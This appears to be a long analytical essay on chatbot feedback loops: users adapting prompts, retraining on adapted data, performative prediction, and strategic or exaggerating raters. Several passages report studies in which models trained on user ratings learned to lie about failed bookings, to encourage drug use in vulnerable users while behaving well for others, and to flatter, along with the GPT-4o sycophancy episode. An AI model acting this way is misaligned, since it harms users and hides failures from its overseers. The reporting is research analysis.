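How much harm this does depends on how the gap varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error and study what happens when only the highest-scoring candidates are selected. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and goal among those candidates falls very slowly as selection gets stricter. But if very large errors are common enough, the correlation can turn negative, so that pushing the score higher does harm. In such cases, even an overall correlation of 0.9 may not justify selecting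 fewer than roughly the top half of candidates, and safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

These results mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. For chatbots the two are probably related, because when a model handles plain prompts badly, users have to put in more effort and more of them leave, which widens the gap between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, raising the measure still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error does. In another of the paper's examples, very large errors are common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so raising the measure pushes the goal to its minimum.

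The measure ranks two models in the wrong order whenever the gap grows by more than the value shrinks. For example, with the chatbot that drove away 40 users, value fell by 28 points and the gap grew by 38, so approval rose by 10. Nobody has published figures on how the gap varies among real chatbots, so it is unknown how often this happens.

### Models that exploit ratings

Ratings can also mislead because training has taught the model to win approval, changing its answers in ways that raise approval by more than they raise value. Then f(x,y) overstates u(t,y), even if the prompt is plain and took no effort. This differs from user adaptation, in which the user changes her prompt to get an answer she really wants and her thumbs-up is honest.

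Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of messages, and used it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a chatbot. When they gave hearts the most weight, users sent 28 percent more of them, and the chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. But people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly, and with too much weight on hearts the chatbot began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request.

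In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie well. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize those users from their background and treated everyone else properly. Adding safety data to the training did little to stop this behavior but improved the model's results on safety tests.

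Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used a different training method on 11 models in three of these settings. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited users more when asked by them whether to try something harmful in a general chatbot setting (0.81), and they also flattered users' political views more (0.72). Most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would behave harmfully. Both studies used simulated users and fairly small models, so they show that ratings can teach models to manipulate users, but not how often this happens in products.

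The flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 is the best-known case from a real product. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account later that week, it explained that it had missed the problem because its automated tests and user trials had looked good and it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

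Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The company said ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, though it didn't blame them entirely. It now treats behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

In its account, OpenAI attributes the failure to training and testing and does not mention users adapting their prompts. However, the two problems can occur together. If users word their questions neutrally to avoid flattery and approve of the balanced answers they get, their ratings do not measure the flattery a plain prompt would have produced.

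The two problems also need different checks. An expert who reads the logged answers can notice flattery or a lie, but can't see that a user had to reword a request to get a good answer. Testing the model on plain prompts would reveal that users need workarounds, but it wouldn't reveal flattery if the people judging the answers enjoy being flattered.

### Does it matter if users get what they want?

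Even if most users get the right answer in the end, having to ask for it in an odd way disadvantages some users. A user who already knows that the chatbot writes 1.5 times the requested length can type 200 as easily as 300. Users are worse off if they haven't learned this, have learned it wrongly, or would have to do much more than change a number.

Suppose a chatbot writes summaries 1.5 times as long as users request. Every user wants 300 words and loses a point for each word over or under. Of every 100 users, 80 ask for 200 words and lose nothing. Ten are new, so they ask for 300 words, get 450 and lose 150 points each. The other ten think the chatbot doubles lengths, so they ask for 150 words, get 225 and lose 75 points each. The average loss is 22.5 points per summary, and it will stay there if new users keep arriving and making the same mistakes.

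Now the developer makes the chatbot keep to the stated length. On the first summary after the change, the 80 adapted users lose 100 points each and the ten who overcorrected lose 150 each, an average loss of 95 across all users. If everyone then notices and asks for 300, nobody loses anything after that, and the change has made up for the initial loss by the fifth summary. If people take five summaries to notice, making up for those losses takes until the twenty-second.

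The objection therefore has some merit when nearly everyone has adapted well. If only one user in 100 were new and one overcorrected, the benefits of the change would not outweigh its harms until the forty-fifth summary, even if people noticed at once. The objection is weaker where writing a good prompt takes work. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed wrote very detailed prompts for programming tasks or guided the chatbot step by step, and one said that supplying the right context could take hours. They may well approve of the final answer, but they would have been better off with a chatbot that needed less help.

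## What happens when the model is retrained on adapted prompts

Retraining on adapted prompts can slowly remove a chatbot's quirks, as long as some users still write plain prompts and the rest keep adjusting to each new version. If experienced users stick to their old habits, retraining can produce a compromise that gives nobody the right answer.

Suppose users of the chatbot that writes 1.5 times the requested length trim or extend each summary to the length they want before using it. The log then records both the length they requested and the length they wanted, which is better feedback than developers usually get. Training fits a single factor k, the average ratio of length wanted to length requested, and the next version writes k times the requested length.

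Let a be the share of users who have adapted, and assume that it is the same at every requested length. (Otherwise the best factor for short requests would differ from the best factor for long ones.) An adapted user who wants t words asks for t/k, so her ratio is k. Everyone else asks for the length they want, so their ratio is 1. The average is

new k = a × k + (1 − a)

and subtracting 1 from both sides gives

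new k − 1 = a × (k − 1)

The error therefore shrinks by the factor a with each update, if adapted users get used to each version before the developer collects the next batch of data. With a = 0.8, k goes from 1.5 to 1.4, then 1.32, and reaches about 1.05 after ten rounds. All of the correction comes from the 20 percent of users who ask plainly. With a = 0.99, halving the error takes about 69 rounds, or nearly six years at Meta's pace of roughly one version a month. With a = 1, everybody's ratio equals k, so the data always match the current model and retraining leaves k unchanged, whatever its value.

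If a developer keeps old logs and trains on all of them, k is still about 1.27 after ten rounds, because many of the logged requests were written for versions that overshot more. If training minimizes the average absolute error instead of the squared error, it fits the median ratio rather than the mean. When 80 percent of users have adapted, the median ratio is the current k, so the chatbot never improves.

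Gradual correction is at least easier on experienced users than a sudden switch to literal lengths. When k falls from 1.5 to 1.4, someone who asks for 200 words gets 280 instead of 300 until she notices.

### Habits that outlast the model

Now suppose the 80 percent keep dividing by 1.5 whatever the chatbot does. Their ratio stays at 1.5, so the new factor is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.4, and it stays at 1.4 after every later round. Among users who want 300 words, those with the old habit ask for 200 and get 280, while the others ask for 300 and get 420. Retraining has reduced the average squared error, as intended, but raised the average error from 30 words to 40. Before retraining, the 80 percent got exactly the length they wanted and the rest got 150 words too many.

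Continued adaptation does less lasting harm because adapted requests change with the model. Each time plain prompts pull k a little closer to 1, the adapted users adjust their requests, and the next round starts from there. Frozen requests are still adapted to the earlier chatbot, so different people now use the same number to mean different things, and no single factor works for all of them.

A small group of users with old habits can keep k above 1 for everyone. If 80 percent of users re-adapt after each update, 10 percent keep dividing by 1.5 and 10 percent ask plainly, k settles at 1.25. The users who re-adapt adjust to whatever the model does, so they affect how long k takes to settle but not its final value. That value is the average ratio among users who don't respond to the model, here halfway between 1.5 and 1.

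Users' prompting habits could plausibly stay fixed, since many people in the chat logs kept their early wording for months. A fixed habit can still become less common as new users replace old ones. If a tenth of the people with the old habit left after each round and newcomers who ask plainly replaced them, k would fall from 1.4 to about 1.14 in ten rounds.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He objected to estimating a relationship from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and using it to predict the effects of a new policy. People had made their decisions with the old policy in mind, so under a new policy they would decide differently and the relationship would change. Lucas wanted predictions to rest on things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's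 preferences.

"People who ask for 200 words want 300" is the kind of relationship Lucas distrusted, because it changes with k. A developer who followed Lucas would estimate the length people want and the trouble they are willing to take, which don't depend on k, and use them to predict what people will ask for under the next model.

The critique applies only to the extent that people re-adapt. If people keep their old habits, the old relationship still holds for them.

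### Performative prediction

The general theory of models that change their own data is called performative prediction, after the paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Deploying a model θ induces a data distribution D(θ). Retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data the previous model induced. Deploying this new model changes the data again.

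A model is stable if, on the data people produce when they use that model, no other model has a lower loss. It is optimal if its loss on that data is lower than any other model's loss on the data people would produce when using that other model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability takes data from one model, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to all the others.

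The stable model and the optimal model can differ. In a variant of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a company predicts which customers will renew a subscription, and its predictions affect whether they do. In one group, the chance of renewing is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50 percent. In the other group, the chance of not renewing follows the same rule. The stable model predicts that 75 percent of the first group will renew, and 75 percent do. The optimal model predicts 83 percent, but only 77 percent renew. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions make the customers more predictable. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the measured loss. By the same standard, a chatbot might do well by discouraging people whose requests are hard to satisfy.

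Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges. It uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss can have. A high value means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum.
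- The smoothness L is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point changes by one unit.

If ε is smaller than γ/L, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εL/γ.

The word-length example fits the theorem. Let z be a user's ratio of length wanted to length requested, and let the loss be ½(z − k)². Its slope with respect to k is k − z, which changes by 1 when either k or z changes by 1, so L = 1. The curvature is also 1, so γ = 1. When k rises by 0.1, the ratio rises by 0.1 for the share a of users who adapt and stays the same for the others, so ε = a. The condition ε < γ/L becomes a < 1, and the theorem's rate, εL/γ, equals a, the factor found above. In this example the stable model is also optimal, because only k = 1 gives newcomers the right length.

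Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one condition doesn't hold. If 80 percent of users adapt and always correct for twice the real error, like the user who mistakes a factor of 1.5 for 2, then ε is 1.6, and k goes from 1.5 to 1.8, 2.28 and 3.05 over three retrainings. Real users would presumably notice that their summaries were too short and stop overcorrecting. The median-fitting developer violates a different condition, because absolute error has no curvature away from its minimum.

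Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, though. When habits are frozen, the data don't change with the model, so ε is 0 and, by the theorem, convergence is as fast as possible. Retraining settles at 1.4 after one round. The basic form of the theory also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, that people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But the habit of dividing by 1.5 comes from an earlier model, and the same people would have formed a different habit if the chatbot had started at 1.4.

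### Anticipating the response

A developer who knew how users respond could set k to 1 at once instead of approaching it over ten rounds. Research on strategic classification tries to anticipate responses in this way. Podimata traces the name to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In that paper, a decision-maker announces a rule, and people then alter their data, with some effort or expense, to get a better result. The decision-maker tries to choose the rule that will work best after these changes. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

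Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, and the best rule to announce is the optimal model. Perdomo and colleagues use this to prove that plain retraining gets close to the best rule without anticipating people's responses, if the sensitivity is low enough and the loss is well behaved. They illustrate convergence with a simulation that starts from real loan applicants' data and uses a formula to generate their responses.

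In the standard model, anticipation requires people to know the decision rule, and the decision-maker to know what those people value and how much effort it takes them to change their data. But chatbot users have to discover the response policy for themselves, and the developer can only guess how much effort a longer prompt takes.

Podimata also separates gaming from real improvement, such as studying harder to get into a school. A similar distinction applies to prompts. A user who learns to mention that she is vegetarian gives the developer information that will still be true under the next model, unlike a user who misstates the length she wants.

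### When the model's influence is strong

People often respond abruptly to a change in the model, which breaks the theorem's conditions. In the simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. The developer who kept changing its mind about self-described nurses was in much the same position. Even where a stable model exists, finding it can be intractable once εL/γ is clearly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved this problem PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a group of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method.

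These difficulties disappear if the developer can switch between several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have done better on all the data that the mixture produced. They prove that any learning method yields such a mixture if it has "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the alternating example, the developer could switch between a model that predicts just below one half and one that predicts just above. Half of the pooled outcomes would be 1 and half 0, and no single prediction would fit them noticeably better than the mixture does.

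The proof requires no assumptions about how people respond, and the result extends to people who respond to the whole history of models, which would include responses shaped by old habits. But it guarantees only that the developer couldn't have fitted the data better, not that users get what they want. A chatbot that kept switching would also be harder for users to learn.

Another obstacle is the number of models the developer must deploy. A second paper by the same two researchers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces it to roughly d × log(1/e), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and e is the error the developer will tolerate. It also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. The word-length example, where d is 1, would need only a handful of deployments. But a chatbot has billions of parameters, and even Cursor,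 which can release a version every five hours, could deploy only about 1,750 a year. The method also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

Hardt's more recent work asks what retraining finds when the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, starts from data that are partly an echo of the current model and partly a signal that doesn't depend on it:

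next model = s × signal + b × current model

The word-length example has this form, with s = 1 − a, b = a and a signal of 1. Here b measures the model's influence. If b is below 1, plain retraining settles at s/(1 − b) times the signal. If b is 1 or more, retraining can still converge with a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions, but it then recovers the signal's direction and not its scale. That is enough to rank answers from best to worst, but not to choose their length, because the chatbot could learn a tenth of the right length.

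A developer can calculate where retraining will end from three successive models, and so skip the remaining rounds. If their factors are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.32, the second change is 0.8 times the first, so b is 0.8 and the process must end at (1.4 − 0.8 × 1.5)/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The calculation is more sensitive to small errors when nearly everyone adapts. With a = 0.99, the factors are 1.5, 1.495 and 1.49005, and measuring the last as 1.49015 instead moves the predicted end point from 1 to 1.33.

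Hardt's "stable signal" is whatever doesn't change in response to the model, which may not be what users want. If users' habits stay fixed, the factors are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4, and the same calculation gives 1.4. The habit of dividing by 1.5 is as stable a signal as the plain prompts.

### Repeated preference training

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) connects this theory to the way developers train chatbots. When developers repeat preference training, each reward model affects the data used to train the next one, because it shapes the chatbot that writes the next answers. A reward model would be stable if developers could train a chatbot on it, collect new preferences, train a new reward model on those preferences, and get the same reward model back.

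Wolf and colleagues argue that the convergence theorem generally doesn't apply here, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the chatbot. The penalty for departing from the starting policy limits this only if it is strong. In their experiments, the penalty's weight β was 0.0001. With that weight, training that found the exact optimum would multiply the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000 if its reward were just 0.001 higher. The theorem therefore can't rule out that retraining goes wrong, though this doesn't prove that it does.

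In practice, the process worked fairly well over four rounds. Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained a small chatbot against much smaller reward models. The gap between the small and large reward models' scores narrowed with each round, though the gains levelled off after the third and some overoptimization remained. Combining the preference data from all rounds worked best.

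That last finding may not carry over to users who adapt. The simulated rater's standards never changed, and the prompts came from a fixed collection, so old data were as valid as new. In the word-length example, keeping all the old logs left k at 1.27 instead of 1.05, because the meaning of a request had changed since those logs were recorded. A developer could avoid the conflict by keeping old judgments of answers and discarding old evidence about what a prompt means, if the developer can separate the two.

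Nobody seems to have measured this loop in a deployed chatbot. Meta found that recent traffic made better training data than older traffic, which is consistent with the loop but may have had other causes. The evidence so far consists of simulations with artificial users and proofs about simplified models.

### Users who settle for the default

The developer in the word-length example knew how long a summary each person wanted. If the developer had instead assumed that people wanted the length they received, everyone's ratio would have equalled k, and retraining would have changed nothing. Castro and colleagues study a developer who makes this kind of mistake with users who find it tiresome to explain themselves.

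Many of these users accept the default. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, the answers vary less than users' tastes do, and that this gap grows as explaining what you want takes more effort. In this first round, the gap arises without anyone making a mistake. The AI has accurate information about the spread of tastes and makes the best guess it can from what people tell it.

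The trouble compounds when the next version learns from those answers as if they showed what people wanted. A version that has seen less variety expects less, so it gives less weight to unusual requests. For bell-shaped expectations, the weight on a user's description is

expected variance of tastes / (expected variance of tastes + error variance of the description)

If the error variance is 0.25, the weight is 0.8 when the AI's prior variance is 1, and 0.5 when it is 0.25. For the same effort, a user whose taste is 2 units from the average at first gets an answer that is, on average, 1.6 units from that point, and later one that is only 1 unit from it. She can explain herself more precisely, but that takes more effort, and at some point she gives up.

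The central theorem gives conditions under which every user gets the same average answer after a finite number of rounds. It assumes that everyone uses the AI, that explaining always takes the same positive amount of effort, and that each version uses the previous version's answers as its estimate of people's tastes. It also assumes that tastes never change, that they are symmetric around the average and within some maximum distance of it, and that no measurable share of people has exactly the same taste.

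The proof depends on the people with the most unusual tastes, who are a distance B from the AI's default answer. The most they can gain by explaining themselves is B², the squared error of that answer, and everyone else can gain less. As the AI's expectations narrow, the effort needed to shift its answer rises without limit. Nobody explains anything once that effort exceeds B², as it eventually does even for the people with the most to gain.

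The theorem's prediction of collapse depends on a limit to how unusual a taste can be. If there is no limit but the variance is finite, as with a bell curve, some people always find it worth explaining their tastes, and Castro and colleagues prove that complete uniformity never arrives in a finite number of rounds. They believe variety still shrinks towards zero for a bell curve, but this is unproved. Their simulations can't settle it, because a computer has to cut off the tails of the curve, and that creates the limit under which the theorem predicts collapse. If extreme tastes are common enough to make the variance infinite, retraining leaves it infinite.

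The most doubtful assumption is that everyone uses the AI, since people can also write their own abstracts. Castro and colleagues prove that if working alone takes a fixed, finite amount of effort, the variance of what people produce never falls below some positive level. In simulations, the variance often rises and falls in cycles. As the AI becomes more uniform, people with unusual tastes leave, their own work brings variety back into the training data, the AI improves, and they return. This requires the developer to have access to what those people produce without the AI and train on it, but a chatbot's logs don't contain that work.

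Adding human work to the training data also helped in the simulations, but whose work was added mattered far more than how much. In a population whose tastes had a variance of 1, adding work from the most unusual 1 percent of people kept the variance of the answers at 0.57. Adding work from the 50 percent closest to the average kept it at only 0.05, since the AI already produced plenty of similar work.

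The model also assumes that the AI returns its single best guess. A real chatbot draws its answers at random, which adds variety. Castro and colleagues expect this variety to weaken the effect but not remove it.

### When tastes change too

All of this assumes that users' preferences stay the same while their prompts change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that change too. In each round, simulated users pick their favourites from the model's outputs, the model trains on those favourites, and the users' preferences drift towards what the model now produces.

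Wei and colleagues prove that if the model trains only on these favourites, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and preferences come to match it. Which output wins depends on where the process began. They also prove that mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to the same end point from any start. At the strength of preference used in their main experiments, the theorem guarantees this only if the favourites make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, although 10 percent was still safe in the experiment.

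The experiment used a generator of small pictures in ten categories. When the simulated users began with a preference for airplanes and the model trained only on their choices, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of its output to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for cats, the model's output moved towards cats. When 90 percent of the training data was reference data, all ten categories kept roughly equal shares of the output. The users in the first run still liked airplanes at the end, so a developer who relied on their ratings would not have noticed a problem.

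## Users who try to change what the model learns

Steering users give up some value now in the hope that the chatbot will learn to serve them better later.

Cen and colleagues call users "strategic" only if they try to change what the model learns, and call those who merely adapt "naive". In research on strategic classification, however, a "strategic" loan applicant usually just responds to a fixed rule. A finding that users are "strategic" can therefore mean either that they adapt or that they try to change what the model learns.

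### When steering pays

The user in the earlier example wants 300-word summaries from a chatbot that writes 1.5 times the requested length. Suppose her only workaround is to add a sentence to every prompt, which bothers her as much as 20 surplus words. If she instead asks plainly for 300 words and gives the 450-word answer a thumbs-down, she loses 150 points rather than 20, so she is 130 points worse off now.

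If she expects to ask for 100 more summaries, a version that kept to the stated length would save her 20 points on each, or 2,000 in all. Steering pays if

chance that her feedback changes the model × 2,000 > 130

which means the chance must be above 6.5 percent. If her rating is one of a million that count equally, she can expect about a millionth of the benefit, or 0.002 points.

A user has more reason to state her preferences if the chatbot has personal memory, as some do, meaning that it keeps notes about her and consults them in later conversations. If she spends 30 points of effort telling such a chatbot how long she likes her summaries, and it remembers, the benefit makes up for that effort by the second summary. The note doesn't retrain the model, but unlike an instruction within one conversation, it changes how the chatbot answers her from then on, whatever other users prefer.

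Rating a response takes so little effort that a user may do it to steer the model even if the effect is tiny. The same user could get exactly the 300 words she wants by using her workaround, then click thumbs-down to complain that she needed the workaround. The developer's log would then record her as dissatisfied with a response that satisfied her.

Users can also act together to change what a model learns. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. The researchers think one person is unlikely to have much effect at scale, but that organized movements can. Using data from the book site Goodreads, they simulated 80 percent of the readers of popular books adding niche titles to their records. A language model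 trained on these records gave much better recommendations to readers who liked those niche books, with little loss of accuracy overall. Few real campaigns would recruit such a large share of users.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that even one user's malicious feedback can lastingly change how a model behaves for everyone else.

### The music-player experiment

The most direct evidence that people steer comes from music recommendation. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and four co-authors recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, and only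 their beliefs about the algorithm differed.

At the start, the researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. For the first session, they asked everyone to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, they randomly split the participants into three groups. They asked one group to behave as usual again, told another that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told the third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song.

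People who had read about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who had read about listening time. The first group gave 2.9 more ratings than people with no new information, and the second gave 3.0 fewer. The drop is more interesting because the instruction about listening time didn't mention likes. Participants seem to have arrived believing that likes matter, and to have used them less once they read that listening time mattered.

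People who were promised recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who weren't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song, apparently so they could judge more music. The promise led to 4.7 extra ratings among people who used music services more than once a week, who presumably care more about good recommendations, and 1.5 among the rest. Participants over 35 also tried to steer their recommendations, but they relied more on clicks and less on quick skips than younger participants did.

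Some of the response to the instructions may have come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers doubt this, since each person saw only one description of the study and nobody knew that clicks on the other controls counted. That is a good defence of the second result, but a weaker one of the first. If people used the likes button more in order to get better recommendations, the instruction about likes should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and it didn't. People who had read about listening time should also have listened longer to songs they liked and cut the others short. Their listening times did vary slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

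Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms on real platforms or "hide" things from them. About 47 percent described clear attempts to steer the algorithms, 28 percent described none, and the other answers were ambiguous. One person had just given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others said they avoid clicking "like" on songs they enjoy, for fear of getting only that artist, or that they use private browsing for anything they don't want to see again.

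The 47 percent is a rough figure. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have prompted people to remember some.

### From recommenders to chatbots

What a rating means depends on what people think it is for, and a chatbot's developer should expect at least this result to carry over. If a company announces that thumbs-up clicks will shape its next model, users may click differently even if the answers and their tastes stay the same. Comparisons between two versions can also mislead, because users may rate more often when they are trying to correct a version they like less.

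But chatbot users have less need to steer. Someone who wants different music from a recommender can often only signal this through likes and skips, whereas a chatbot user can say what she wants in the prompt and get an answer immediately. A recommender also adjusts to each person within minutes or days, while chatbot ratings, if the developer uses them at all, usually go into a shared model released weeks later. And the researchers told participants in the experiment what the algorithm tracked, which few companies tell their users.

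Personal memory makes a chatbot more like a recommender. A user might ask about a friend's illness in a temporary chat so that the chatbot won't treat the illness as her own, much as people browse privately.

Steering can also help the developer. Cen and colleagues show in a theoretical model that when a platform's algorithm is fixed and the platform's interests are close enough to the user's, a forward-looking user can improve the platform's results by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. For example, a user who asks plainly for 300 words and honestly marks down a 450-word reply gives the developer what it needs to correct the length in retraining.

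Problems arise when the developer uses the same data to predict what people would do with a different algorithm, which is the mistake Lucas warned economists about. In an example from Cen and colleagues, the platform gets worse results when it considers a wider range of explanations for users' behaviour, although doing so would normally help.

### How far ahead a user must look

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali works out how much foresight users need to steer an algorithm. In the model, users first commit to a rule for what they will accept, and the algorithm then responds in whatever way keeps them engaged longest. This reverses the order in strategic classification, where the algorithm moves first.

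The users in Shirali's paper have only partial control over themselves. They decide deliberately whether to start using something, but impulse determines how long they continue. Long use is therefore a poor sign that they value it.

One of the paper's examples is an engineer who wants quick answers from a chatbot whose owner earns more from long conversations. Suppose a quick answer is worth 10 points to her and a long tutorial 8, and tutorials keep her chatting twice as long. Most other users like tutorials, so the chatbot offers them by default. If she always accepts, she gets 8 points each time. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing that time, but her refusal reveals that she prefers quick answers, and she gets them from then on.

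Let γ be the weight she puts on the next interaction relative to the current one. Adding up everything she expects to get, refusing pays if

10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

or γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of interactions she takes into account. With r_b for the value of what she wants and r_a for the value of what the algorithm prefers to give her, the condition is

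1 / (1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here her horizon must exceed 10/(10 − 8), or 5. If she looks less far ahead, she accepts the tutorials every time, and the chatbot has in effect steered her. The threshold would be 10 if a tutorial were worth 9 points to her, and 2 if it were worth 5. Steering the chatbot therefore takes the most patience when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when she loses least in each interaction by giving in.

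Suppose she also has a button that signals disinterest and takes 1 point of effort to press. Instead of having to refuse tutorials to show what she wants, she can press the button and still accept a tutorial just under half the time. (If she accepted more often, tutorials would still bring more use than quick answers, because each one keeps her twice as long.) Her first interaction is then worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 points instead of 0, and the threshold falls to (10 − 3)/(10 − 8) = 3.5.

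A button with a smaller penalty would help her even more, and one with a 4-point penalty wouldn't help at all. The button doesn't need a large penalty to deter users who like tutorials, because they have no reason to press a button that removes them. By contrast, the request to "think hard" was a believable sign of a hard question only if the wait put other people off.

What the model learns also depends on other users. If enough users want quick answers and would refuse tutorials, quick answers become the default, and nobody has to give anything up to get them.

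The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. The algorithm also learns about the individual user during a session, without retraining. So the model fits a chatbot's memory of one user much better than it fits ratings pooled across many users, where the engineer's refusal would barely affect what she gets next.

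### Raters who exaggerate

When several people's judgments shape one model, each has a reason to exaggerate what she wants. Suppose three raters tell a developer how long summaries should be, and the developer trains the model on the average. They want 200, 300 and 400 words, so honest answers average 300. If the third rater says 700 instead, the average is (200 + 300 + 700)/3 = 400, which is what she wants. The first rater can respond by saying 0, but that only lowers the average to 333.

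If the developer used the median, the third rater would gain nothing. The middle answer is 300 whether she says 400, 700 or 7,000.

Most raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. Someone with a mild preference for longer answers might honestly pick the longer one 60 percent of the time. If she picks it every time, the reward model will treat her preference as strong. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accounts for this by letting each rater answer as if she had different preferences (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025).

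One of its examples has two raters who each care about only one quality. The paper leaves the qualities abstract, but here the first rater's is brevity and the second's is friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, so it is worth 0.5 to each rater and 1 in total. Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on friendliness, so it is worth 0.75 to the first rater, nothing to the second, and 0.75 in total. A method that maximizes the total picks A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to her and its total falls to 0.5. The method then picks B, which gives her 0.75 instead of 0.5.

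Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single rater who misreports like this can, in the worst case, ruin the result for everyone, however many honest raters there are. She can do this only if she can misstate how strongly she prefers an answer. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), if raters can misstate only which answer they prefer, not how strongly, preference training converges to a rule under which nobody gains by lying.

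### The price of honesty

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the total value that the best policy would provide. This limit is a third with three raters and 1 percent with 100, and collecting more data doesn't raise it.

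The proof treats training as an election and uses a famous result from the 1970s, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody ever gains by misreporting, it must always follow the same voter. (A rule that uses chance may also mix in choices between two fixed options, which doesn't improve the bound.)

A method that always follows one rater gives that rater no reason to lie, but it can serve the group badly. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to the first of three raters and nothing to the other two, while answer B is worth 0.99 to the first and 1 to each of the others. A method that follows the first rater picks A, for a total of 1, when B would have provided 2.99. The first rater gains 0.01 over what B would have given her, and the other two each lose 1.

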